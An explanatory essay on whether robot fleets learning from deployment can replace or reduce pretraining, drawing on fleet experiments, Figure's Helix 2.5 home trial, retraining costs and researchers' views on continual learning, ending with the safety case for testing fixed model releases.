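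Most of this learning also took place before the robots did useful work. About 94% of the waste-sorting episodes came from practice rooms, where people set out rubbish and reshuffled it during the day. In the offices, the robots reduced the weight of misplaced waste by 53% and 52% in two quiet periods during the pandemic, but by only 39% after more people returned. Herzog and colleagues attribute the drop to more varied rubbish, including overflowing bins and packaging too large for the gripper.

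Fleet projects since then have mostly started from pretrained VLAs. The 96-robot fleet raised its success rate at packing phones from 79.2% to 98.3% with 9,834 episodes, less than 2% of the attempts used to train QT-Opt. This ratio doesn't measure the value of pretraining, because packing a phone and lifting an object are different tasks and the phone policy had already learned from demonstrations and corrections. Still, the gap shows why few developers would now choose to start with a scripted policy and collect half a million attempts.

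### Being useful enough to deploy

Deepak Pathak's "chicken-and-egg problem" is a further objection to starting from nothing. If a shelf robot attempted 102 cartons a day and succeeded 20% of the time, it would fail about 82 times a day, and no shop would want it. The maker could move the robot to a practice room until it improved, but that practice would be an initial training run.

People can at first supply the skills a robot lacks. The company 1X is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot that will arrive with basic autonomy. Owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks, according to Market Business News. A robot like this could collect experience in homes before it can do all the work alone, although the maker has to pay the experts.

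Developers can also record people without using a robot. Understanding AI reports that in May 2026 the startup Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free, with cameras on the cleaners' caps, and planned to sell the recordings to robotics companies.

Even a few demonstrations can save a lot of trial and error. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot learned to hammer a nail. It needed 50 hours of training with rewards for partial steps, and its grip was awkward. With 25 human demonstrations, it needed about six hours and used the hammer better.

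Once a fleet has some skills, its own recordings can serve as pretraining for later tasks, but people still have to help it learn the first ones. MT-Opt's robot arms took less than a day to collect about 11,000 attempts at lifting a cloth and 3,000 at covering an object with one. A policy trained on these attempts and the fleet's earlier recordings succeeded 70% of the time at lifting and 44% at covering, compared with 33% and 5% for a policy trained on the two new tasks alone.

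### Making up for less pretraining

*SOP* provides the best direct test of whether a fleet can make up for less pretraining. It compared three starting policies, trained on an eighth, half and all of about 160 hours of demonstrations of the fleet's tasks. Each policy then learned online from working robots.

The half-data policy shows how much fleet experience can add:

| Addition to the half-data policy | Success before | Success after |
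|---|---|---|
| 80 more hours of demonstrations | 57.6% | 61.2% |
| Three hours of online learning | 57.1% | 80.0% |

The three hours are wall-clock time, so if four robots worked throughout, as in the largest of the paper's restocking-only tests, they supplied at most 12 robot-hours. Even by that count, each robot-hour of online learning raised success about 40 times as much as an hour of extra demonstrations, probably because the online data included this policy's own mistakes.

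After three hours of learning with the fleet, a policy pretrained on 80 fewer hours of demonstrations therefore outperformed one that never learned online. But when all three policies learned online, those with more pretraining still finished higher. A maker that cut pretraining would improve its robots substantially through fleet learning but still end up behind a rival that kept the pretraining and used fleet learning too.

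All three policies started from π0.5, a VLA already pretrained on internet data and many other robot recordings. The researchers varied only the last 160 hours, so their results also don't show what would happen if fleet data had to replace the internet data.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure, a US maker of humanoid robots, tested the value of much more pretraining. Its Helix 2.5 model first learned from Index, the company's collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks. It then trained on picking up toys, folding towels and making beds. Figure tested the robot in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where it had collected none of the data for these chores, using toys, towels and bedding that were not in that data.

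Figure's comparison isolates the effect of pretraining well. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure trained two policies with the same chore data, network design and settings. One started from random parameters and the other from the model pretrained on Index. Judges scored the attempts without knowing which policy controlled the robot. An attempt failed if the robot didn't finish the whole chore or if a person stepped in for safety.

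The pretrained policy succeeded in 56% of attempts and the other policy in 9%. The pretrained policy made 67% of beds, folded the towels in 62% of attempts and cleared the toys in 40%, according to NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行*. Because the scoring is strict, the toy result understates the robot's skill. A robot that has to collect 14 toys, and succeeds with each one 94% of the time, collects all of them in only about 40% of attempts.

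Pretraining also reduced the need to learn on site. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, needed data from the place where it would work. Helix 2.5 used half as much task data and had the same success rate across the 30 new homes as Helix 02 had at a single site, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). If a household robot can reach a 56% success rate on its first day, it has much less to learn from that household.

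The trial doesn't show that fleet learning is unnecessary. The robot still failed at 44% of its chores, and Figure did not test whether a week of practice and corrections would have helped. It also did not try to improve the 9% policy with fleet experience, so nobody knows how many robot-hours would close the gap.

Pretraining may also make later learning more effective. The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained policies to sort eggs by colour, with and without videos of people doing the task. Without the videos, extra pretraining stopped helping after about 60% of the pretraining data. With the videos, performance kept improving as pretraining increased, so the additional pretraining had made the policy better at learning from people. If the same is true of learning from a fleet's recordings, a maker that cuts pretraining would also have robots that learn less from those recordings.

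### What a robot-hour is worth

By the number of hours, a large fleet would soon overtake the datasets used for pretraining. The 96 phone-packing robots were in service for about 6.9 hours, not counting lunch:

96 × 6.9 ≈ 660 robot-hours

The largest openly available collection of robot demonstrations, ABC-130K, contains 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI. The fleet would match that in just over five days, but eight days is a more realistic figure for recorded work because an average of only 65 robots were working at any moment.

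A robot would learn far less about the world from those hours, because nearly all of them would show a phone going into a box at one site. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports 373 tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments in 1,000 hours of Index. At that rate, 660 hours would cover about 246 tasks, 756 objects and 77 environments.

A formula from survey statistics shows how quickly repetition loses value:

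effective number of episodes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of episodes at one site, and ρ is the similarity between them, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.05, the 9,834 episodes from one site are equivalent to only about 20 independent ones. If 100 sites each supplied 98 episodes, the total would be nearly the same but equivalent to about 1,700 independent episodes. The formula describes how well a sample measures an average, not how well a network learns from it, but the problem is similar. After thousands of episodes under the same lamps, a network would learn almost nothing about different lamps from one more.

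MT-Opt provides direct evidence that varied experience helps even with a narrow task. A policy trained to lift a plastic sausage using 12,000 successes and 4,600 failures succeeded 3% of the time. The full 12-task policy, trained on the same sausage successes and recordings from other tasks, lifted the sausage 39% of the time. Many of the extra recordings showed the arm lifting the wrong object, which helped the policy learn what didn't count as a sausage.

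Repetition is better for reliability. If a robot fails once in 100 attempts, the 96-robot fleet produces about 98 examples of that failure in a day. A dataset that spreads 660 hours over 246 tasks averages less than three hours per task and may not contain the failure at all. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of teleoperated recordings are useful for training, so there are also fewer usable demonstrations than the recorded hours suggest.

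A fleet that works in many shops would collect more varied data than one at a single site, but recordings of people can accumulate even faster. Users of Figure's app upload 30 minutes of video every second. At that rate, they would supply 43,200 hours a day, about 65 times as much as the phone-packing fleet. The videos don't record motor commands or grip force, so robots still have to supply that data.

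### Replacing the next full retraining

If the shelf robot's maker has a good pretrained policy and updates it every month, it may not need to train a new one from scratch. The evidence for this is fairly good over short sequences of tasks. A policy that replays some old recordings can perform nearly as well as one trained on everything at once, although it may lose its skill in altered scenes. Nobody has shown that this works through years of updates to a large VLA, and *SOP* lists learning new skills without catastrophic forgetting as an open question.

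The maker doesn't have to choose between small updates and repeating the whole initial run. It can keep the original pretrained model and periodically train a fresh copy on all the fleet's recordings. For the 4-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation of training computation, with the same monthly updates, the three options cost:

| Training | Operations | Share of the initial run |
|---|---|---|
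| One monthly update on new data | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.1% |
| Fresh copy trained on a year of fleet data | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 1.2% |
| Repeat of the initial run | 2.4 × 10²³ | 100% |

Restarting from the saved model once a year takes little compute compared with the initial run, and it removes damage that has built up over twelve updates, much as RECAP's restarts do after every round. The fresh copy learns old and new tasks together. The maker can also leave mislabelled episodes and recordings that a household has withdrawn out of the new training data. Deleting a recording from storage doesn't remove its influence from a policy that has already trained on it.

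Herzog and colleagues collected new data a week at a time, each time training on all the data gathered so far.

Restarting from the saved model doesn't fix gaps in its original pretraining data. If that data contained few shiny objects, every fresh copy has the same gap until fleet data fills it. A new network design may also need a new initial run. Figure trained Helix 2.5 from random parameters, whereas Helix 02 had started from a pretrained image-and-text model, so fleet updates to Helix 02 would not have produced Helix 2.5.

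A robot fleet's recordings can outlast the policy that produced them. If the manufacturer stores them in a form that other models can use, it can include them in the next initial training run. Fleet learning would then improve that run, even if it didn't replace it.

### Learning from experience

The same disagreement exists in AI research more widely. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI systems should learn mainly from their own interactions with the world. They assume that high-quality human data is running out in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know. They also assume that systems can get good rewards from the world, such as a measured heart rate or an exam result, instead of depending on people's opinions of their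 answers.

Results from robots provide some support for this. FERT's policies beat the average human operator after training on their own successes, and LWD's robots improved at long tasks after the fleet went online.

The other premises fit robotics less well. Human data for robots is scarce, but it is not running out, since people can keep recording themselves. Figure's result suggests that robots can gain a lot more from this data. Rewards are also harder to obtain than the argument implies, because people still labelled most of the outcomes in the recent fleet experiments.

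In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton went further than the joint essay and argued that a system able to learn continually would not need a special training phase. He pointed out that animals don't have one. Supporters of pretraining can reply that evolution prepared animals before birth, while a robot has no such preparation unless its maker supplies it. A foal can walk within hours of birth, which would be hard to explain if it had to learn everything from its own attempts.

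Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a different kind of learner to Patel in November 2025. Companies would release something like a very able, eager student, who knows little about any particular job and learns it after deployment, including through a period of trial and error. This depends on the system learning from few examples, as people do, but Sutskever thinks current models generalise much worse than people.

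Evidence from robots supports Sutskever's point that models need far more practice than people do. MT-Opt needed about 11,000 attempts to reach a 70% success rate at lifting a cloth, while a person would need very few. Newer policies learn faster. For example, SOP's half-data policy gained 23 percentage points in three hours, but people were watching and correcting it, and it had already seen the tasks. Sutskever's student would also arrive with a great deal of initial training, and on-the-job learning would replace only the attempt to teach it every job in advance.

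### Many copies, one learner

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Patel compared current language models to a music student who has to stop after every mistake and pass written notes to the next beginner. He argued that human employees become valuable because they build up context and learn from small failures, which models that forget each session can't do. If models could learn on the job, copies of one model could work in many jobs and pool what they learned. Patel thought such a model might quickly become superintelligent, even without further advances in algorithms.

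Pooling assumes that what one copy learns is useful to the others and that training can combine these lessons without making performance worse. Small-scale tests with robot fleets have had mixed results. Larger fleets generally learned better, but some small ones ended up worse than they started, and averaging across arms with different calibration worked poorly. Pooling speeds up learning only where copies can get experience quickly. A thousand software copies can finish a thousand tasks in minutes, but robots take longer because they have to wait for physical events, such as a carton coming to rest.

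In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he had put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, and he changed his mind largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. That progress is weaker evidence about robots. A computer can check a formal proof without a physical test, so a model can practise on an enormous number of problems before release. No comparable checker exists for physical outcomes, such as whether a jar will stay on a shelf.

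### Bigger training runs and longer memory

Others expect larger training runs and long context to make most on-the-job learning unnecessary. Context is the information a model can use at one time without changing its parameters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in early 2026 that these methods could be mostly sufficient even if nobody solved continual learning. This depends on broad training teaching a model how to adapt, so that it only needs to read about a new job or watch someone do it for a while.

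Some robots already adapt like this, as the drone in changing wind did. Understanding AI reports that the robotics company Skild trained a walking policy in simulation for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and that the policy could still control a four-legged robot after engineers sawed the robot's legs in half. If enough variation in training can prepare a robot for shortened legs, it might also prepare one for worn gripper pads.

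However, walking is a favourable case because simulators reproduce it well. They model friction and soft objects less accurately, and both matter a lot when a robot handles cartons, cloth and food. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated manipulation in 94,200 environments. The resulting policy could do several real-world tasks with rigid objects, such as putting an apple on a plate, but the team left cloth, rope and tight insertions for later work.

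Video also fills up the context quickly. A robot that stores one image per second from each of three cameras, at 256 tokens per image, fills a million-token context in about 22 minutes. The robot could keep written notes instead, and a note such as "the left pad is worn, so grip harder" might be enough for a simple change. The exact movement that saves a tilting carton is much harder to write down. Notes can also be wrong, so a maker that shares them across a fleet would have to test them much as it tests new parameters.

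For the shelf robot, long context looks most promising for facts about one shop, such as where the oat milk goes this week. Changing the parameters makes more sense for skills that every robot will need for months. Larger initial training runs could leave fewer of these skills to learn after deployment, but only if their data covers the situations robots will meet in shops.

### One model to examine

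Another argument for a fixed training run is safety. It produces a finished model that people can examine before anyone is exposed to it. They can test it for rare failures, try to provoke dangerous behaviour and decide not to release it. The results still apply to the deployed model because its parameters don't change. In Figure's trial, for example, the company used one fixed set of parameters for each chore in all 30 homes, so somebody could retest the models that achieved those success rates.

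The argument depends on the tests finding the dangers that matter and on the world staying similar enough for the results to apply. Silver and Sutton challenge the second assumption, pointing out that a fixed system can become badly suited to a changing world, while one that learns from experience can notice the change and adjust. The shelf robot's worn gripper pads are an example of such a change. A frozen model also keeps any fault that its testers missed.

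Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience brings its own risks, partly because a system that acts by itself over long periods gives people fewer chances to step in. But they think the slowness of physical experience offers some protection, because a system that has to try things in the real world can't improve faster than the world responds. A large fleet weakens that protection, since 96 robots can collect in one day what would take a single robot more than three months.

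Examining a robot's policy requires a fixed version, which is a strong argument against updating the policy every few minutes. Fleet learning can meet this requirement through monthly releases, since each release is a fixed model. A robot with a frozen policy can become unsafe, which is a reason to monitor and correct it but doesn't justify installing an untested correction.
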